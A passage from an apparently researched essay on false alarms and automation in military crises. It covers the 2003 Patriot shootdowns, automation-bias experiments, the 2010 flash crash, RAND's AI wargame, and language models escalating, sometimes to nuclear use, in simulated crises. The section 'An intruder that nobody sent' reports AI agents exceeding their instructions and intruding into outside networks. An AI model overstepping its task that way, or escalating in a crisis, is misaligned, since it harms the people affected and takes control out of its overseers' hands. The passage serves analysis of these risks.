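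As a more general remedy, the board proposed that American analysts set out several explanations of the other side's behavior and estimate how likely each one is and how much harm would result from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 they could have judged Soviet fear to be an act and still have taken care not to provoke a country that might really be afraid. Suppose they gave real fear only a 20 percent chance, but thought that ignoring it would do 100 times as much harm as falling for an act. The expected harm from dismissing the fear would then be 25 times that from taking it seriously.

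RYAN illustrates a danger of this method. Andropov could have used the same reasoning to justify the whole operation, on the grounds that even a small chance of a surprise attack warrants any amount of watching. His error was to consider only the danger of missing a real attack. A false belief that an attack was coming could have led the Soviet Union to strike first, and a warning model that leaves out that danger will be biased toward alarm however good its data are.

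People who distrust a satellite alarm can wait twenty minutes to see whether missiles arrive, but there was no set time after which RYAN's staff could rule out the expected attack. RYAN faded only as the attack failed to come and the leaders most worried about it died or lost their posts. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station tried to discuss RYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow, who answered with an obscenity. The reporting continued, and in September 1987 a Soviet summary of indicators for a sudden nuclear missile attack dealt with NATO's plans to eliminate its missiles.

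## Patriot missile shootdowns in 2003 and human supervision of automatic weapons

Petrov could only report an alarm, but the crew of a Patriot battery can respond to one by firing. Patriot is the US Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles, and its crews often have less than two minutes to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. Nobody had a reason to retaliate because the jets were on the same side as the batteries, but in a crisis between rivals, the same mistake could kill the other side's pilots.

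### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and a computer follows it as a "track". The computer compares the object's flight with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles. It also sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. This system is called identification friend or foe (IFF). Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. If the object flies like a missile and does not answer, the computer marks the track with a missile symbol.

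Three soldiers work in the battery's control station, a shelter on a truck. An officer told U.S. Air Forces Central that they can have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorizes it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can still abort a missile in flight.

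John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an antimissile system built to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been an enemy warhead. Patriot works in lower, crowded airspace, where its rules could not reliably handle ambiguous objects, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for step-by-step human control, and the Army was very pleased with the results.

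### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry into the first shootdown. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent toward an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet and killed both crew members.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed a track coming straight at them, marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. Their equipment queried the track and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence.

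The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could check Mode 4 but lacked the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry thought this had made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognized the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

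The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was also so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it, because it covered models from around the world. The inquiry wanted a narrower description based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

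### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people a chance to check the target again before firing.

In April 2003, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but his batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar, found a Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot. The standby rule was meant as a safeguard, but it caused an order to get ready to work as an order to fire. Perrow's warning about added safeguards applies almost exactly.

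The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command center had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, known as ghost tracks. If that happened here, the batteries agreed because of a shared fault, and their agreement was not independent confirmation that the jet was a missile.

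An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and he doubted that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

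The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

A very accurate system can still be dangerous when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. American Patriots shot down friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in 20,000. But they fired only 11 times, so 18 percent of their targets were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the error rate per flight had stayed the same, only about 0.2 percent of the targets would have been friendly. Crews' trust in the system would therefore have been reasonable in a massive missile attack,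 but it was misplaced in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air defense systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited heavy missile attacks better than the 2003 war. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

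The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed satellite radio links for battalions and better identification software among the changes already made.

### Why supervision is harder than it looks

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this kind of work. An operator who directly controls a weapon knows what is happening because he is doing it, but a supervisor has to watch a machine that is nearly always right, notice when it is wrong, work out the situation and take over within that minute. As the machine keeps running smoothly, he checks it less and his own skills fade.

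Automation can increase the need for training, because a supervisor has to understand both air defense and how the computer reaches its conclusions, including the conditions in which it fails. But after 1991 the Army cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

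*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) adds that operational tests had already shown the computer misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training, largely rote drills, never covered the test results. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode. In 2004, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

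Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense and says that Patriot units did not qualify as high-reliability organizations. Ding agrees that ghost tracks were hard to foresee, but points out that crews and pilots knew about the identification failures long before the war. He blames a development process in which soldiers tried the software only when it was nearly finished and too expensive to redesign, and he doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference. That is too pessimistic in the case of the Tornado, because a crew that knew about the misclassifications might have waited, and the British inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft.

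### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

The Tornado shootdown is a doubtful example of automation bias, because the Patriot crew had almost no other evidence with which to check the computer. In an experiment, researchers can control what people see and whether the machine is right.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries that included the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds a teammate then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The teammate was an AI or a human analyst, either extensively tested or still in testing. Its opinion was right or wrong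 at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for people with some background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

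However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The advice was right about half the time, and participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by following a teammate who might know. The study is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about who defers to it too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

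| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, share of rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to follow correct AI advice, share of rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make an error by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, they took the survey three years after the civilians, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment also could not measure errors in which people fail to act because a machine gave no warning.

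The bottom row is weaker evidence that people reject good advice than it looks. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so expected if the count included every easier round with AI advice, since each cadet played five easier rounds and four of the nine conditions involved an AI. If it did include them all, a cadet who was already right and whose AI teammate agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

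Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the teammate was described as extensively tested, although teammates described this way were no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues interpret the extra switching as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but responding to such a label is sensible only if it is accurate. The Patriot crews had also been assured that their system was reliable.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. This supports the concern raised by the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 that a better warning system may make people more willing to act on its mistakes.

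An organization can also build excessive trust into its procedures. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to check targets from the Israeli system Lavender were probably wrong. They think its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Training individual operators to be more skeptical would not correct such a policy.

### When too little trust is the danger

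After a Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm only because no more Iraqi missiles came.

He thinks crews need to let the computer work when many missiles arrive at once, because people who insist on checking each one will be overwhelmed. Even a smaller attack leaves little time. General Dan Caine said a Patriot crew defending Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles had about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail", according to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched*.

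By a rough count, using Patriot's automatic mode probably saved more lives than turning the system off would have, even in 2003. Patriots killed three airmen but stopped nine missiles, so they saved lives overall if those missiles would have killed more than three people in total. In 1991, a single Scud that a Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Better supervision might have saved the airmen while still stopping the missiles. This count leaves out any harm beyond the loss of the aircraft and its crew. If the aircraft belongs to a nuclear-armed rival, a mistaken shot could do far more harm.

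Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of too little trust in automation. They write that the ship's automated combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew rejected that identification. According to Ding, Aegis may also have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received data on a descending aircraft, which would explain why several of them reported that the airliner was descending toward them. If so, the crew also trusted a misleading output from Aegis.

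### USS Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking the strike group that night. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the findings.

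The cruiser Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed intermittently, partly because of a software fault that the Navy later found across the fleet. The data link that shared aircraft positions kept dropping out. An airborne warning plane had radar problems, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system the Gettysburg used.

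These faults explain only part of the mistake. They made the jets appear as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). People on the ship then decided that the unknown aircraft were missiles, whereas in Kuwait the computer had identified the Tornado as a missile. The ship's watch had just come on duty and did not know that the IFF was failing, but "multiple data points" should still have shown that the jets were friendly, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Some people called for a cease-fire, but the crew either did not hear them or ignored them. The investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent".

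The Navy also found that others could have prevented the shootdown. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that night's mission. The Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The Berkeley researchers had admired the habit of making such challenges on carrier flight decks. The Navy did not list AI among the causes, and the captain himself decided to fire.

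### What a human supervisor needs

A person can prevent accidents like these only if they have enough time to think, information that does not depend on the machine's judgment, the authority to stop the weapon, and practice with cases in which the machine is wrong.

| | Time | Independent information | Authority | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | About one minute | Missing: no Mode 1 codes and no direct link to headquarters | Present | Missing: training neglected false alarms |
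| F/A-18 | Very short, and the launch was automatic | Doubtful: the radars could mislead one another | Present, but the officer did not realize his order would fire a missile | Missing: mostly rote drills |
| Gettysburg | Short: full radar coverage returned just before the firing | Partly present, but the watch did not know the IFF was failing | Present | Weak: little time with the strike group |

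All three crews had the authority to hold their fire or abort a missile, which is the main thing that political pledges of human control promise. The American crews of June 1980 also had direct sensor data and enough time to compare it with their screens, and they correctly rejected the warning.

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but a crew facing a real ballistic missile cannot have much more time. Independent information and practice are easier to provide. A working link to headquarters would have helped the crew in Kuwait within the same minute, and training on the computer's known errors would have given them a reason to use the link. Hawley is not sure even this would be enough, because he no longer knows what training would be adequate for such work. He adds that American air and missile defenses had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human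 control" that nobody clearly defined. In practice, the armed forces could meet it by putting "a warm body" at the console.

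## What happens when automated systems react to each other

Each Patriot shootdown involved a failure on one side, such as a dead transponder or a safety rule that backfired. Deterrence involves two sides, though, and their automated systems can also cause an accident by reacting to each other, even when each works as designed. No war has yet provided a well-measured example, but a stock-market crash has, because exchanges record every trade.

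### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The two federal agencies that regulate futures and stock trading, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report at length. The trouble began in the E-mini, a contract investors use to bet on the S&P 500 share index or insure against a fall in it.

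At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it already owned. Prices had been unusually volatile all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. The company used a program set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in four of those minutes. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

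At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard operates when a cascade of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out none of them. It then reopened with an auction. The pause ended the fall. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund company's program, which had started the fall, kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

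The pause applied only to the E-mini. Buyers had also withdrawn from many individual shares and funds, and those prices kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The chairman of the SEC later testified that as the markets closed, officials from the exchanges agreed on a common rule to cancel these trades. In June, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators began a trial of circuit breakers, which halt trading in a single stock when its price moves too fast.

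### Did the fast traders cause it?

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were suspected of causing the crash. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that they held too few contracts to have caused or prevented it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts and others like them bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of 30,000, five times that maximum. Arbitrageurs filled much of the gap by buying the cheap E-mini contracts and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

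The fast traders made the fall worse. Kyle explains that their buying slowed it in the first minutes, but they then sold what they had bought. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves, a pattern known as the "hot potato" effect. This raised trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster because it was set to sell a fixed share of volume.

A simple model shows how sensitive such a loop can be. Suppose other trading produces a steady *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If volume in one minute is *V*, the program sells 0.09*V* in the next, and total volume becomes *B* + 0.09*mV*. Volume settles at *B*/(1 − 0.09*m*) as long as *m* is below about 11.

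| Times each contract changes hands | Volume settles at |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 times *B* |
| 10 | 10 times *B* |
| 12 | Never settles, and grows until the program or the buyers run out |

No single firm would notice much difference between five trades and ten, but that change raises the total volume, and with it the speed of the selling, more than fivefold. The values of *m* are invented, unlike the 9 percent figure.

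Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it, second by second. When prices collapsed, the fast traders' buying and selling kept the same relationship to price changes, but the slower market makers' did not. The fast programs were therefore behaving much as they did on an ordinary day, and an inspector who tested each one alone would probably have passed it. The official report drew partly on an early version of this research, so the two sources are not fully independent. The crash fits Perrow's description of a normal accident, and the five-second pause in trading helped because it briefly loosened the coupling.

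### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US research institute, fears that armies could suffer something similar. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he argues that rival militaries will hand more decisions to machines because faster reactions win battles. Once both sides have done so, he argues, the machines will act faster than people can follow, and an accident can spiral out of control because battlefields have no circuit breakers.

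The argument that automated systems could start a war by reacting to each other depends on two more premises. The first is that the systems sometimes surprise both sides, which is plausible because rivals keep their military software secret and cannot test it against each other's. The second is that the governments keep fighting after they learn what happened. A clash that both governments disown would be expensive but would not become a war.

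The comparison with markets is least reassuring where it concerns stopping.

| | Markets in 2010 | Rival militaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared system | One exchange handled every E-mini trade | None; each side sees the other only through its own sensors |
| Pause | The exchange stopped everyone at once, under a rule set in advance | Each side can stop only its own forces, and may lose by stopping first |
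| Referee | Regulators could examine every trader's records | Nobody can examine both sides' records |
| Reversal | Exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades | Nobody can raise the dead |

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania draws the same parallel with 2010. It argues that a human in the loop may only delay escalation unless there is some way to halt it on all sides of a conflict. Scharre asks how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed, but has no good answer.

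Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A trading program can send and cancel thousands of orders at almost no cost, but a ship takes hours to arrive and a battery runs out of missiles. More importantly, a loop forms only if each system's response sets off the other's. Two Patriot batteries on opposite sides of a border will not fight each other, however fast they are, because each reacts only to things that fly toward it. The danger comes from systems whose defensive response looks to the other side like an attack, such as drones that pursue an intruder or cyber defenses that strike back. Cyber operations most resemble trading, because software takes few resources to send and arrives at once.

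Much also depends on what leaders fear when they hear the news. Horowitz (2026) accepts that the speed of AI-enabled warfare and accidents involving AI could threaten stability between nuclear powers, but argues that the effect will depend fundamentally on each side's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Schelling's comparison shows why. A president who has lost fifty drones in a minute can spend a day finding out why if his missile submarines are safe. He may think he has less time if the drones were protecting those submarines or hunting the other side's.

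A loop can also run at human speed. Phua (2026), in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, notes that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what a warning means. Faster warnings may therefore lead to more visible precautions, such as extra surveillance that the other side mistakes for a search for targets. Each government then reacts partly to the effects of its own caution. This might have happened in 1983, with people making every decision, if General Minter had raised the readiness of his aircraft. Phua suggests asking whether a response is visible and reversible, which is more useful here than asking whether a human approved it.

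### RAND's wargame of 2020

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study led by Yuna Wong, describes one of the few attempts to play out such a conflict as a game. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four countries had AI and many autonomous systems. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

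Junichi Fukuda recounted the moves for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in 2020. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was old-fashioned enough to operate without it. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

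Next, on its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The two allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. The game ended there, although the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

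Wong had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. For a while they did, and the absence of crews seems to have made it easier to start shooting. "The first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature," she said. RAND concluded that manned forces may deter better than unmanned ones. It also found that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, which was roughly the American and Japanese arrangement, though this left the initiative to China. Escalation was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side.

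RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account of the moves gives that conclusion limited support. The fastest systems in the game, the autonomous missile defenses, provoked no reaction when they were switched on. The one-ship blockade caused confusion because nobody on the other side understood it, and a slower one would have been just as confusing. People decided to sink the submarine. Opaque advice and cheap targets seem to have done at least as much harm as speed, so the game is better evidence for inadvertent escalation than for a flash war in Scharre's sense.

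RAND's findings also come from a single game. It was set in an imagined future, so the people who designed and ran it determined how fast the autonomous forces acted and what mistakes they made. Fukuda cautions that results depend on who plays. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that a game played only once or twice is useful largely for showing how and why the players make their decisions. RAND's game did well by that standard, since few people would have predicted what happened with the destroyer. Estimating how often such a crisis escalates would require playing the game many times and changing one thing at a time. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment closer to that. Players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival nuclear power, and researchers randomly varied how much the players knew about the rival's use of AI.

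### An intruder that nobody sent

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can cause another kind of accident. An agent might enter a foreign computer network because it misunderstood its task or because nobody had told it where to stop. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had intruded into outside networks without anyone intending it. These intrusions did not lead to a military crisis, but a state that found one in its nuclear command network could mistake it for a deliberate attack.

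American and Chinese security experts raised that possibility in September 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports on papers by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a long-running dialogue between the two countries. In their scenario, an AI system interferes with nuclear command or launches a military cyber operation, and leaders in Washington or Beijing have minutes to judge whether the other government has attacked. The system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been taken over by someone else. Jiang adds a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

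Investigators usually describe the problem after a cyberattack as attribution, or working out who did it, but here correct attribution could make matters worse. Suppose technicians correctly trace the intruding software to a Chinese military laboratory. Its code and route may look the same whether a general sent it or a researcher lost control of it. Even a deliberate intrusion might be spying, which governments do to each other all the time, rather than preparation for an attack.

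Waiting can show whether a missile alarm is false, but it would not settle the question here, because an intruder can stay in a network for months. An intruder can also damage the systems leaders would use to check whether their fears are justified. NORAD once counted a sensor's unexplained silence as a possible sign of attack, and an agent that crashed a warning computer by mistake would cause the same silence.

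After an unintended intrusion, the obvious remedy is for the responsible government to say that it was an accident, and Jiang proposes a hotline for this purpose. The message is less credible the more often a government would also send it after a deliberate attack. Suppose that leaders consider accident and attack equally likely, and that their rival would always admit an accident but would also claim one after half of its attacks. The message then raises their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 to 67 percent. If the rival would claim an accident after every attack, the estimate stays at 50 percent. As unintended intrusions become more common, claims of accident become more believable, which gives attackers more reason to make them falsely.

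There is some evidence that people do not panic in such situations. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players about cyber weapons and nuclear command. Players who feared that their own nuclear systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who could get into the enemy's systems and became overconfident about attacking its nuclear forces. This suggests that the victim of an accidental intrusion might not rush to strike, but the country whose agent got in might discover an unexpected advantage in the middle of a crisis and become overconfident. The players also faced rivals who acted deliberately, so the study cannot show how people would respond to an agent that no one had ordered to intrude.

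### Sabotage as a deterrent

A 2025 proposal would make intrusion itself a means of deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, consider a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that comes too close, and so deter one another from trying to win the race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the available means as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks.

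Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable line for deterrence, while progress toward superintelligence has no comparable one. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of stable deterrence and finds that the MAIM proposal does not yet meet the conditions. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, objects that rivals may misjudge how close a project has come to superintelligence.

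A false alarm under MAIM could take two forms. A government might wrongly conclude that a rival was on the verge of superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage, because the punishment threatened under MAIM is a malfunction, and large computing projects also malfunction on their own. If a training run failed because of bad cooling, the government running it might blame a rival and retaliate for an attack that never took place.

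In some respects these alarms would be safer than NORAD's. Building an advanced AI system takes months, so a government would normally have days or weeks to check a report. A cyberattack on a data center need not kill anyone, and the players in RAND's game changed their behavior in response to deaths. But these advantages hold only while cyberattacks still work. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI projects may become very hard to penetrate, which would leave states only the threat of missile strikes and create a "dangerously unstable situation". A state that acted on a false alarm would then be bombing another nuclear power's territory.

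*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by arguing that the danger exists with or without its proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja write that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and the right stabilizing measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. The original strategy suggested several, including clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centers built away from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what goes on inside them.

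If MAIM's proponents are right that the threats will come anyway, critics should compare it with sabotage that follows no agreed rules, against which it looks better than it does against nuclear deterrence. Agreed steps of escalation would give a government milder options than bombing, and openness would help it tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. But neither would let it learn much from its mistakes. When officers waited for an explosion in Tampa in 1962, its absence soon showed them that their warning had been false. If a government sabotages an AI project and no superintelligence appears, that doesn't show whether the project was harmless or the sabotage stopped a dangerous one.

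## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In RAND's 2020 wargame, people played the governments and the AI was imaginary. Researchers have since run games in which real language models play the governments. These games can run for hundreds of turns at little cost, and the models write out reasons for their moves, although those reasons may not be what produced the moves.

### How a simulation runs

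A researcher writes a prompt that gives the model a role, such as president of a nuclear-armed state, and describes its forces, its rival and the crisis. The model picks an action from a menu that may run from a trade agreement to a nuclear strike. Software, or a second language model, works out the consequences and adds them to the prompt for the next turn. Each action has a severity score, so researchers can measure escalation by how the scores change from turn to turn.

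*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI at George Mason University, describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

Three studies from around 2024 raised the questions that later work took up. In the first, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight simulated countries in scenarios that began neutrally, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use, though peaceful actions remained more common. The most erratic model was the only one trained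 without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) took this as a sign of how much such training matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the other two studies. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

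### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states resembled the superpowers of about 1960. Alpha had better technology and more warheads, and Beta had a much larger army.

The models chose from an escalation ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. They received descriptions of the options but not their scores.

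| Options | Range | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Complete surrender to a symbolic concession | −95 to −5 |
| 1 | Return to the starting positions | 0 |
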